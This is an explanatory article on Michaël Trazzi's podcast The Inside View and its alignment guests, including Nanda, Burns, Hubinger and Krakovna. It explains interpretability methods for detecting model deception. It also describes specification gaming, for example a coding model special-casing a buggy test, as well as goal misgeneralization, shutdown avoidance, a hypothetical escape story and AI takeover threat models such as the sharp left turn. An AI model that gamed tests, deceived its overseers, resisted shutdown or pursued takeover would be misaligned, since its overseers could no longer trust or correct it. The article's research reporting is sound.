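# The Inside View podcast's interviews with AI alignment researchers

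## What is The Inside View, and which alignment researchers did it interview?

The Inside View is an interview podcast and YouTube channel about artificial intelligence (AI) and its possible dangers. Michaël Trazzi, a French former AI safety researcher, started it in 2021 and made it on his own. The last episode on its audio feed went out in August 2024. Many guests worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers and users intend.

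Trazzi worked in the field before he began interviewing. *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), an essay he told to a journalist at age 29, describes him as a former safety researcher from Saint-Cloud, near Paris. According to Briefly's summary of the essay, he studied computer science and AI in Paris and drifted into media.

On the show's website, Trazzi explains the name with a definition he found on Google. Taking the inside view means predicting from the details of the problem at hand, while taking the outside view means predicting that it will turn out as similar cases did in the past. For example, a builder who estimates how long a kitchen will take by adding up the days for plumbing, wiring and tiling is taking the inside view. A neighbour would be taking the outside view, often correctly, in predicting that the kitchen will run a month late because every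 other kitchen on the street did.

Among AI safety researchers, the phrase has taken on a slightly different meaning. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews from the research organisation FAR.AI, asked people to answer from their own internal model of the world rather than defer to others, and called this their inside view. Either meaning fits the purpose Trazzi gave his podcast, to make "a place where people discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI". Existential risk here means the chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future.

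One reason to want inside views on the future of AI in particular is that people disagree about which past cases resemble it. Shahar Avin, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, compared predicting AI to predicting the industrial revolution. The forecaster Alex Lawsen argued on the show that fitting curves to past economic growth is not enough to forecast human-level AI. But careful people who reason from details can reach very different conclusions. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the technology, put the chance of AI destroying the world at 7% in her 2022 interview. Curtis Huebner, then head of alignment at the open-source research group EleutherAI, thought in July 2023 that humanity was 90% "toast".

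### Terms the guests take for granted

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The weights start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors.

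A network's activations are the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. After training, the weights stay fixed but the activations differ with every input, so researchers who want to know what a network is doing with a particular sentence look at the activations.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to produce a whole answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training, much of it based on people's ratings of their answers. This training gives a concrete example of the alignment problem, because an answer that people rate highly may still be false or not what the developers wanted.

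In July 2023, Jesse Hoogland discussed developmental interpretability on the show. This research agenda addresses the risk that a dangerous capability such as deception might form inside a network during training without anybody noticing. Hoogland's method is to watch the network's internal structure while it trains and look for abrupt changes, much as a physicist looks for the temperature at which iron becomes magnetic. He thinks this could help because singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, ties such changes to the geometry of the network's errors.

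### How the interviews work

A typical episode is a long conversation, often two hours or more, that Trazzi prepared, recorded and edited himself. His September 2023 interview with Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, ran almost three hours. He opened it by saying he wanted to know "exactly what guides you, guides your worldview", and whether any events had changed Bach's mind.

Trazzi collected some of the questions from his audience on Twitter. He usually kept these for the end, although Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI spent about 25 minutes on them near the start. Some were quite technical. For example, listeners asked David Bau, who studies how language models store facts, where his account of that storage fails.

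Trazzi also published full transcripts. A typical one, *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, is a word-for-word text divided by linked headings. For many episodes, he then posted selected quotations on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites that people in AI safety read. In one post, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (Trazzi, 2023), every quotation ends with a "full context" link to the transcript. Readers who doubt a quotation can therefore check what the guest said before and after it, which is harder with most podcasts.

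In the summer of 2023 Trazzi tried something much shorter. He had set himself the challenge of a video a day (and admits to missing some days), and several of the resulting interviews covered a single paper from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning:

- Alexander Pan took 20 minutes over a benchmark that measures how far AI agents give up ethical behaviour for reward.
- Erik Jones explained in 22 minutes how to search automatically for prompts that make a language model produce a chosen output. Jones had tested the method on two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and found that some of the prompts also worked on GPT-3.
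- Tony Wang needed only three minutes to describe how to beat Go programs that are stronger than any human player.

Bau's 24-minute interview from the same weeks covered a technique for editing a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

Collin Burns also came on to discuss one paper, but his episode lasted over two and a half hours. He described how he became convinced that alignment mattered and argued that AI research itself might plausibly be automated within five years. He went through the paper's method, results and limitations, and near the end he talked about how he chooses what to work on. The episode fits the show's name much better than the short interviews do, because it explains why somebody would spend years on the question as well as what the paper found.

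### The guests

The table lists the main technical episodes. The exact dates and lengths come from the episode list of Trazzi's *The Inside View*, except for the lengths of the 2022 interviews, which are based on the chapter times in the show's notes.

| Guest | Date | Length | Post at the time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | 2021 | – | Research fellow, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Speed of AI progress; whether training can produce a model with goals of its own |
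| Robert Miles | 2022 | Over 2 h 40 min | Maker of YouTube videos on AI safety | Explaining AI risk; recent progress; avoiding disaster |
| Ethan Perez | 2022 | About 2 h | Research scientist, Anthropic | Tasks on which larger models do worse; using one model to find another's failures |
| David Krueger | 7 January 2023 | 2 h 45 min | Assistant professor, University of Cambridge | Coordination; alignment research in universities |
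| Victoria Krakovna | 12 January 2023 | 1 h 52 min | Research scientist, DeepMind | Arguments that advanced AI ends in ruin; sudden jumps in capability |
| Collin Burns | 17 January 2023 | 2 h 34 min | Second-year PhD student, Berkeley | Finding what a language model knows without labelled answers |
| Jesse Hoogland | 6 July 2023 | 43 min | Research assistant in Krueger's lab | Developmental interpretability |
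| Neel Nanda | 21 September 2023 | 2 h 4 min | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Reverse-engineering the algorithms inside networks |
| Evan Hubinger | 12 February 2024 | 52 min | Head of alignment stress-testing, Anthropic | Deceptive behaviour that survives safety training |
| Owain Evans | 23 August 2024 | 2 h 15 min | Research associate, Berkeley; head of a new safety group | What models know about themselves |

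These are release dates, and some interviews were recorded much earlier. Siméon Campos, who works on AI governance, recorded his episode in October 2022, and it appeared at the end of April 2023, after GPT-4 had made parts of it out of date. Trazzi recorded Aran Komatsuzaki's interview in June 2022 and released it in July 2023. He had decided it was too old to publish, then watched it again and found it interesting how excited Komatsuzaki had been about InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Trazzi recorded and released the Evans interview in the same month.

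The show's early episodes covered a mix of subjects. The first guest, Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, talked about alignment, and Hubinger followed soon after, but other episodes covered AI-generated art, brain-computer interfaces and how to build a €25,000 computer for machine learning. For one early episode, Trazzi turned an economics report by Phil Trammell, his former roommate in Oxford, into about 30 diagrams. By 2022 the show focused on AI progress and its risks.

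Trazzi also invited people who doubt the usual case for worrying about AI. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist at McGill University, thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any economically valuable task a human can, is not a coherent concept. The philosopher Raphaël Millière disputed "scaling maximalism", the idea that making models bigger is enough to reach AGI. Breandan Considine, a PhD student at McGill, was far less worried about the risks than most alignment researchers. In the notes to that episode, Trazzi says he disagrees with many of Considine's assumptions, and that he invites such guests "so that everyone in the AI community can talk to each other more".

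The governance guests disagreed with some of the scientists about whether to slow or pause AI development. Holly Elmore, who organised protests in favour of a pause, was interviewed in January 2024. Irina Rish, a professor at the Université de Montréal, had explained in an earlier episode why she did not want to slow AI down.

Trazzi's website recommends his interviews with Burns, Krueger and Nanda to listeners interested in alignment research. Krueger is a slightly odd choice, because he told Trazzi that he did not have an alignment agenda in the usual sense. He said, "I think agenda is a very grandiose term to me." In his experience, machine-learning researchers at his level or above would talk about pursuing a few research directions. His own approach was to hire talented people who understood machine learning and cared about the problem, and then see what happened. His seven PhD students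 were supposed to drive their own research.

Other guests were happier with the word "agenda". Burns wanted more people working on new agendas from first principles, and the Evans interview begins with "Owain's Agenda". Hoogland, whose programme is one of the most complete agendas featured on the show, worked in Krueger's lab.

Some of this is only a difference in vocabulary. Krueger had specific questions that he wanted people to test, and one of them concerned a story familiar to LessWrong readers. In the story, a superintelligent system answers one yes-or-no question a day. It works out what the outside world is like from tiny rounding errors in its hardware, then plans an escape. Krueger doubted that this could happen, but thought researchers should find out how much data a system needs before it can narrow down which world it is in. He could also imagine a household robot that has never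 left the house. It might have many possible models of the world and no way to choose between them, then learn very fast once it went for a walk.

The rest of the difference is about how much technical work can achieve. Krueger did not think anyone could solve alignment. He expected methods to keep improving, but not enough to make AI existentially safe. He thought most of the risk lay in development and deployment, where companies trade safety against performance, and he did not expect research to eliminate those trade-offs. So people would have to be able to agree not to build or release certain systems, which would take broad support in universities and beyond. Someone who believes this has less reason to commit a whole lab to one method.

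His later career fits that view. MATS's *David Krueger*, a profile from a training programme for safety researchers, lists him at the University of Montreal and the AI institute Mila, combining technical research with outreach and advocacy. He also founded Evitable, an organisation he discusses in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*.

### After the last episode

In March 2026 the podcast directory radio.fr listed 52 episodes of *The Inside View*, the newest being the Evans interview of 23 August 2024. The same episode was at the top of Apple's listing in June 2026. Besides Trazzi's interviews, the 52 episodes include short readings of other people's essays, an hour-long retrospective, and a few episodes in which someone else asks the questions.

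The change of direction began before the feed stopped. In May and June 2024, Trazzi published 23 videos on YouTube, including eight paper walkthroughs and four animated explainers. They were part of a plan he set out in *Making 52 AI Alignment Video Explainers and Podcasts*, an appeal for funding to make a video a week for a year. He planned to fly to San Francisco that September to record more interviews in person.

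Trazzi instead made a documentary about SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The state's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Trazzi's reports on the funding site Manifund, he expected the documentary to take six weeks. It took 27 and came out on 5 May 2025. By then he was unable to make weekly videos, and he has since closed the project that was to pay for them.

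From August 2025 Trazzi worked full-time on short videos for TikTok and YouTube, a project he describes in *Grow An AI Safety TikTok Channel To Reach Tens Of Millions*. The clips are mostly from other people's interviews. He spent five or six hours a day going through podcasts for the best moments, then cut and captioned them for viewers who would never watch a full episode.

He has since also become a campaigner. In September 2025, he began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters, days after another activist had started one at Anthropic's offices (The San Francisco Standard, 2025). He released a 22-minute film, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, in January 2026 (Trazzi, 2026). In March 2026, he was speaking for the protest group Stop the AI Race, which wants the heads of AI companies to commit publicly to a pause if their rivals do the same (Campbell, 2026).

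## What did Neel Nanda and Collin Burns explain about reading a model's internals?

Anyone who runs a neural network on their own computer can print out every activation, but the result is a long list of numbers. Nanda and Burns explained on the show how researchers might find out what those numbers mean. Nanda wanted to understand the whole computation, while Burns wanted to extract only whether the model treats a given statement as true.

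In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, recorded in August 2023, Nanda defined his field as reverse-engineering the algorithm that a trained network has learned. The field depends on what he called a bold hypothesis, that networks have an understandable structure even though most of machine learning treats them as black boxes. Training favours whatever algorithms are easiest to build from the network's parts, whether or not people can read them, and Nanda was betting that these algorithms also "make sense to humans". He thought researchers had to keep testing this assumption because "it's so, so easy to trick yourself".

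### Addition on a circle

When Trazzi asked for an example, Nanda picked the algorithm he was most confident he had found. It performs modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. One way to compute this is to turn the numbers into angles. Each hour is 30°, so 7 is 210° and 8 is 240°. They add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°. A full turn ends where it began, so the result is the same as 90°, or 3 o'clock.

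A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. Adding two angles then takes some school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 7 and 8 o'clock, the first line gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock again.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network used rotations to add, which Nanda had not expected.

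The network uses five rotations, each at a different speed. At the speed labelled 14, adding 1 turns the angle through 14/113 of a circle, or about 45°. The network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle turned per unit, and the score peaks at 1 when c is correct. One speed would not be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high. At speed 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, since eight steps make almost exactly a full turn. At speed 35, the same answer scores −0.99. The network adds the scores from all five speeds, which gives the correct answer a clearly higher total than the others.

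To check that the network really uses the formula, the researchers measured how much each product of sines and cosines contributed to the activations just before the output. At speed 14, one direction in the activations was 44.6 cos a cos b − 43.6 sin a sin b, which is very nearly a multiple of cos(a + b). They found the same pattern at the other four speeds. Deleting any one of the five speeds from the output made the network's errors much worse, while deleting everything else reduced its loss (the measure of error used in training) by 70%. So the network was relying on the rotations, and the rest of the output was mostly noise.

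Nanda was careful not to oversell this. He told Trazzi that the network had memorised the value of each wave at 113 points, which is easy, and had not learned trigonometry in general. He was impressed that training had led the network to use sine waves at all.

The paper also explained a puzzle called grokking. A network like this one quickly learns to get every training example right but still gets nearly every new one wrong. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it abruptly starts getting the new ones right too. Since Nanda and colleagues knew which algorithm to look for, they could remove the five speeds at each stage of training and measure how much worse the network did on its training examples. For the first 1,400 passes it did fine without them, so it was only memorising. From then until about pass 9,400 it relied more and more on the rotations, but still did terribly on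 new examples. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Nanda called grokking an illusion because the ability had been growing gradually, though ordinary tests didn't show it. However, the measurements took a lot of manual work, apply only to this task, and cannot be used to predict when a jump will come.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls the task a canonical problem. It still takes the rotations as established, and explains how training produces them. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers had found that different training settings can lead networks to solve the problem with quite different mechanisms.

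Nanda ran into a similar problem in work with Bilal Chughtai, whom he mentored. They extended the rotation idea to other tasks, such as shuffling five objects, and found that networks with different random starting weights learned different versions of the algorithm. By the time of the interview, someone had published what Nanda called a "fairly compelling rebuttal" of their account, which he said he had not read yet. In 2025 he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that follow-up work had found mistakes in their paper.

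### Why "Nanda" comes after "Neel"

Nanda's next example came from real language models. "Nanda" does not usually follow the word "Neel", but if "Neel Nanda" has already appeared five times in a text, "Nanda" is a very good guess the next time "Neel" comes up. Language models make this guess using components called induction heads.

Transformers use attention to move information between words. Each word gets a query (what information to look for), a key (what information the word has) and a value (the information itself). The network compares a word's query with the key of every earlier word and collects values from the best matches. But it checks each key separately, so the key for "Nanda" doesn't show that "Neel" came just before it.

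The network solves this in two steps. An attention head in an early layer copies information about each word onto the word after it, so the earlier "Nanda" is labelled "comes after Neel". When "Neel" appears again, an induction head in a later layer uses that label to find "Nanda" and makes the network more likely to predict it.

This also works on random strings of text with some repetition, so the model cannot just be relying on memorized common phrases. Nanda and his former colleagues at Anthropic first found induction heads in toy models with two layers, then in models with up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). Nanda had since spotted them in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. He thought this was one of the best pieces of evidence that researchers can learn something about big models by studying tiny ones.

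### What Othello-GPT represents

Researchers often use a linear probe to look for information inside a model. The probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the total reliably separates, say, nouns from verbs, the activations contain a direction for that distinction. Nanda warned that a probe that is too powerful can compute the answer itself. If the probe were GPT-3, for example, it could identify nouns whatever the model underneath was doing. He also warned that even a simple probe may detect information that the model never uses.

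Nanda's example was Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without being given the board or the rules. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could recover the position of the pieces from the model's activations, but that linear probes did poorly. The paper excited people because it suggested that a model trained only to predict the next item in a sequence could learn a representation of the world behind it. Nanda found it strange that linear probes did poorly, since he expected models to represent things as directions.

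The probes had been trained on the wrong labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to label each square black, white or empty, and got about 75% right. (Always guessing the most likely label for each square gets 62%.) When they changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to as much as 99.6%. This makes sense because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides and the rules are the same for each, so the next move depends on whether a piece belongs to the player or the opponent.

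They also checked that the model uses this information. They added the "mine" direction to the activations, which in effect flipped one piece on the model's internal board, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made 2.7 errors on average without the change and 0.1 with it. It doesn't rely only on the board, though. Late in the game, it often finds the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the full position.

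### More concepts than neurons

A layer with 1,000 activations could hold only 1,000 concepts if each concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others. Language models seem to store far more facts than that. Nanda's example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk. A model should store facts about him, but a neuron (one of a network's units) reserved for him would almost always be inactive.

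Instead, the model could use 50 neurons that all respond to Yudkowsky, each of which also responds to 100 other people. When his name comes up, all 50 push the activations in the Yudkowsky direction. Another person's name activates only a few of these neurons, so the push in that direction is much weaker. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition, and it causes some interference. The interference does little harm when features are rare, because they seldom appear together. If two unrelated names each appear in one text in a thousand, exactly one of them appears in about one text in 500, but both appear in only one in a million.

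Superposition makes it hard to read a network one neuron at a time, because a single neuron might respond to Yudkowsky, Barack Obama and lists in Python code. Nanda called superposition probably the biggest open problem in the field.

Much of the early evidence came from toy models. Researchers at Anthropic had trained a tiny network to represent a set of rarely active features in fewer dimensions, and found that it arranged them in shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra. Nanda loved their paper but bet that most of the geometry would not show up in real language models. He and Wes Gurnee, another researcher he mentored, looked for superposition in real models and found groups of neurons that respond to compound terms such as "blood pressure" and "social security". Such terms are ideal for sharing neurons because the same word cannot complete both at once. Nanda thought it was "kind of embarrassing"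 that this was basically the first real case study of superposition in a language model.

### How Nanda does research

Nanda described three ways of working. Sometimes he has a guess about what a model is doing and runs experiments that should succeed if he is right. When the experiments go suspiciously well, he gets nervous and tries to prove himself wrong. When he has no idea what is going on, he plots things and follows his curiosity, which he called "trying to gain surface area". He said that most of his biggest insights had come from this last approach.

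Trazzi objected that Nanda had elsewhere stressed the need to be surprised by models, which sounds like the opposite of starting with a hypothesis. Nanda replied that he needed both, because someone with no expectations has trouble noticing a surprise. He advised having at least two hypotheses and assuming they are probably wrong.

Nanda was harsher about alignment researchers who build elegant theories from toy models and never check them against "the real language models we care about". He considered this a crucial mistake because real models are "messy and ugly and cursed". His own best-known work is on a network that can only add, but he could check every step of the algorithm it used, and he did not claim that larger models work the same way.

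### Burns's search for truth without labels

Burns, by contrast, was worried about training on people's ratings, which he expected to stop working once models make claims that people cannot check. He told Trazzi that every alignment failure he found scary involved an AI system deceiving humans. But if a model represents what is true, perhaps researchers could read this from its activations without relying on its answers or on human judgement.

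Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and give the model two versions, one answered "Yes" (x⁺) and the other "No" (x⁻). A linear probe turns the activations for each version into a probability, p(x⁺) or p(x⁻), that it is true. Nobody tells the probe the right answers. It learns by minimising this loss, averaged over many questions:

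[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. A probe that always gives 0.5 and 0.5 would be perfectly consistent, but the second term penalizes this uncertainty, making the loss 0 + 0.5² = 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tried the method on six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of the questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for simply asking the models. It was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. A probe trained with the correct answers got 83.7%, so the method still had plenty of room to improve.

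In the most interesting test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions meant to mislead the models. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe stayed accurate on the same model, at 83.8%. Burns was hoping for this result, but it comes from only one model, because most of the others were not misled.

The weakness is that the loss doesn't measure truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, if a probe gives 1 and 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't, both terms of the loss are always zero.

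The proof does not show that a probe would learn something so silly in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. The method's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead. In another test, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes detected her opinion. The method seems to find whatever stands out most in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to an unstated assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, which may not be true.

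The critics had been keen to use the method themselves. In a post about the paper, *Discussion* (2023), they estimated a more than 95% chance that the method would not directly help with alignment, and a 70% chance that other methods relying on consistency without labels would not either.

### Detecting deception, then and now

Nanda noted the same gap before this critique came out, telling The Inside View that Burns had no detailed account of how the probe tracks what it is supposed to track. He thought the approach needed few resources, was easy to scale and was better than nothing, and that it would be embarrassing if it worked and nobody had tried it. He put mechanistic interpretability in the "big if true" category. It might fail completely, but if it succeeded, researchers could tell a model that is doing the right thing from one that has only learned to say what people want to hear.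 If the models were capable enough, both kinds would behave identically and differ only in their internal algorithms.

Nanda guessed in 2023 that researchers could in theory answer "most reasonable questions" about why GPT-4 did any particular thing. He thought the main obstacle was that people were still bad at interpretability. He also asked listeners not to count on his field to solve the problem.

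By September 2025 Nanda was less ambitious, telling 80,000 Hours that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". Even a simple question about which sport Michael Jordan plays sets off many small rules of thumb at once, and a full explanation would have to cover them all. He no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model was not deceiving anyone, and he did not expect any other method to do so either. His earlier guess was about what is possible in principle, so this does not quite refute it. But he now preferred to pursue a good chance of a medium-sized success over a small chance of an enormous one.

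Nanda had also become "a big convert to probes". His team had found that simple probes could detect harmful requests even when a user had tricked the model into complying, and that they needed little enough compute to run on every conversation. Such probes are easy to train and test because people can label requests as harmful or harmless. Nanda pointed out in the same interview that it is much harder to establish whether a model is lying or just mistaken. Burns was trying to avoid this problem by doing without labels, and it remains unsolved.

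In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind formally announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress, and they recommended trying the simplest methods first. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested. Adding a direction to the activations had worked better than more complex techniques.

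Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on understanding networks completely, but now puts more effort into work that should help safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning reveals less. The team also investigates real incidents, including attempts by models to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

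Meanwhile, some researchers have become more optimistic about the original goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata had made the video that inspired Nanda's own YouTube walkthroughs of papers. The essay revisits InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, make at least 99% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that their neurons also have roles that researchers can describe concisely and use to predict when the neurons will fire.

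Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If it holds up, researchers can study neurons directly, and Nanda's guess about GPT-4 will look more plausible than it did in 2025. But that would not settle the question of deception. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that even a complete list of a model's concepts might not include one for lying, because deception could emerge from many simple rules that look harmless on their own.

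## What did Victoria Krakovna and others say about how alignment could fail?

In January 2023, Victoria Krakovna talked to Trazzi about how a model might become misaligned and whether anybody could stop it in time. Krakovna worked at DeepMind and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. She spoke for herself in the interview, not for DeepMind.

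### Bad objectives and wrong goals

According to *Paradigms of AI alignment*, Tufts University's announcement of one of her talks, Krakovna is often best known for her database of specification gaming. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective while defeating its purpose. Suppose a company rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. One task asks for a program that adds two numbers, but one of the tests mistakenly expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program would fail, but the model can get full marks with a program that returns 5 when both numbers are 2 and adds normally otherwise.

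Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the objective is correct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from a video game. An agent got a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and it learned to run right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it headed for the right-hand end and ignored the coin.

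The company can fix its coding task by correcting the test. The video game's reward was already correct, so its designers would instead have to move the coin around during training. To know to do that, they would have to notice that going right had always led to the coin.

In AI Impacts' later *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna called the evidence for specification gaming strong, citing over 70 examples from AI as well as examples from human institutions. With language models, though, she thought it was a judgement call whether a case showed gaming or just a lack of ability. She found the evidence for goal misgeneralization weaker, and all of it was behavioural. Researchers had seen systems act as if they had the wrong goal but had not found that goal inside the network.

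Krakovna also put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 15 years at around 10%. She was most worried about misaligned systems seeking power, but she thought the evidence for power-seeking was quite uncertain, and she had seen no convincing evidence that language models pursue goals. She estimated that about 60% of her view of the risk came from conceptual arguments and 40% from examples.

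### The sharp left turn

One argument she examined came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Hubinger worked when he was first interviewed. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicted that an AI system will at some point start to do well far outside its training, mastering fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not carry over. Soares called this a sharp left turn.

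His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes whose hunger and sex drive led them to pass on their genes. Their descendants eventually became clever enough to understand reproduction and plan for it, but they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to prevent it.

Soares also gave a reason to expect the same of AI. A system learns the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, so its abilities reinforce each other. Nothing similar pushes it towards its developers' goals. And whatever its goal, a capable system has a reason to avoid shutdown, which works against any training to accept it.

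Krakovna told Trazzi that the argument for a sharp left turn sounded concerning but was vague. When her team at DeepMind discussed it, they found they were interpreting it differently. She also wanted an explanation of how a sharp left turn would happen in an actual machine-learning system, since the original argument was mostly based on evolution. This mattered because the team would want to direct more of its research towards surviving a sharp left turn if one was likely enough.

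She therefore divided the argument into three claims:

1. The system's capabilities jump rapidly instead of improving gradually.
2. The alignment techniques that worked before the jump stop working.
3. Humans cannot intervene effectively.

The written version, *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022), is slightly more careful. It requires only that capabilities spread to many fields. A sudden jump is optional, though it would make things more dangerous.

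For capabilities to spread that far, the system would have to do much of its learning outside the training process, just as human culture changes faster than human genes. A model might write documents to itself and build on them later. A sudden jump would also need something else, such as one missing skill that holds back many others. For example, a model might be good at programming and persuasion but not know that it is an AI system in training. If it worked this out, it could start using all its existing skills in plans that take its own situation into account.

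Alignment techniques would stop working only if the new abilities came from somewhere the techniques do not reach. Most alignment training adjusts a model's weights. If a prompt or a growing memory unlocks an ability that was already there, further adjustments may come too late. Krakovna and colleagues left most of this claim for a future post, so it is the least developed of the three.

Humans would fail to intervene if the change was too fast to notice, or if they noticed it but could not make enough progress on alignment in time. Krakovna's examples of successful intervention were stopping the training run, agreeing on safety standards, and learning from "warning shots", smaller accidents that happen first.

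A co-author of the post later wrote that in the AI catastrophe the team pictures, capabilities generalize widely, people fail to intervene, and existing techniques miss something important, such as when interpretability tools fail to detect deception. This scenario doesn't require a sudden jump or a complete failure of those techniques, so someone who finds the sharp left turn far-fetched could still accept it.

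In 2023, Quintin Pope disputed the analogy itself in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, arguing that evolution's left turn happened for reasons specific to evolution. One difference is that genes do not record what an animal learns during its life, whereas training stores what a network learns directly in its weights. Others have argued that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, the reverse of what Soares expects. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, attributes some of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision AI systems will have.

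Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in 2026 that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. But he thinks the arguments make this outcome plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it.

### Would a takeover plan have to be original?

Trazzi asked Krakovna whether an AI system would find plans for disempowering humanity in its training data. She doubted that the internet contains many effective ones. A plan that gets past society's defences would require thinking differently from humans, so the system would have to generalize beyond what people have written about AI takeovers.

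Krakovna's analogy was Move 37, a move no human had thought of, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. She argued that an AI system able to cure cancer or solve coordination problems would need the same sort of creativity, and that it is hard to remove the ability to find harmful solutions without also removing the ability to find useful ones. Yudkowsky (2022) had made this point in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, by arguing that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

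A LessWrong commenter replied that some ways to disempower humanity need no unusual thinking. The commenter guessed that a person 90% as intelligent as Elon Musk in every respect could probably destroy humanity, which would put the threshold below the smartest human. The commenter admitted to being new to the subject and deliberately left out the details, so readers cannot check the claim. The comment also conflates causing an enormous catastrophe with taking control from people who are fighting back, which is what Krakovna was talking about and may be harder. Even so, an AI system would not need an unusual strategy like Move 37 to be extremely dangerous.

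### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky, who also worked at MIRI, thought that somebody would have to use a dangerous AI system to prevent a worse one. Powerful chips are everywhere and AI methods keep improving, so he expected that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. A careful company that built only weak, safe systems would not stop any of them. If all the big companies held back together, they would only delay the danger until smaller ones caught up.

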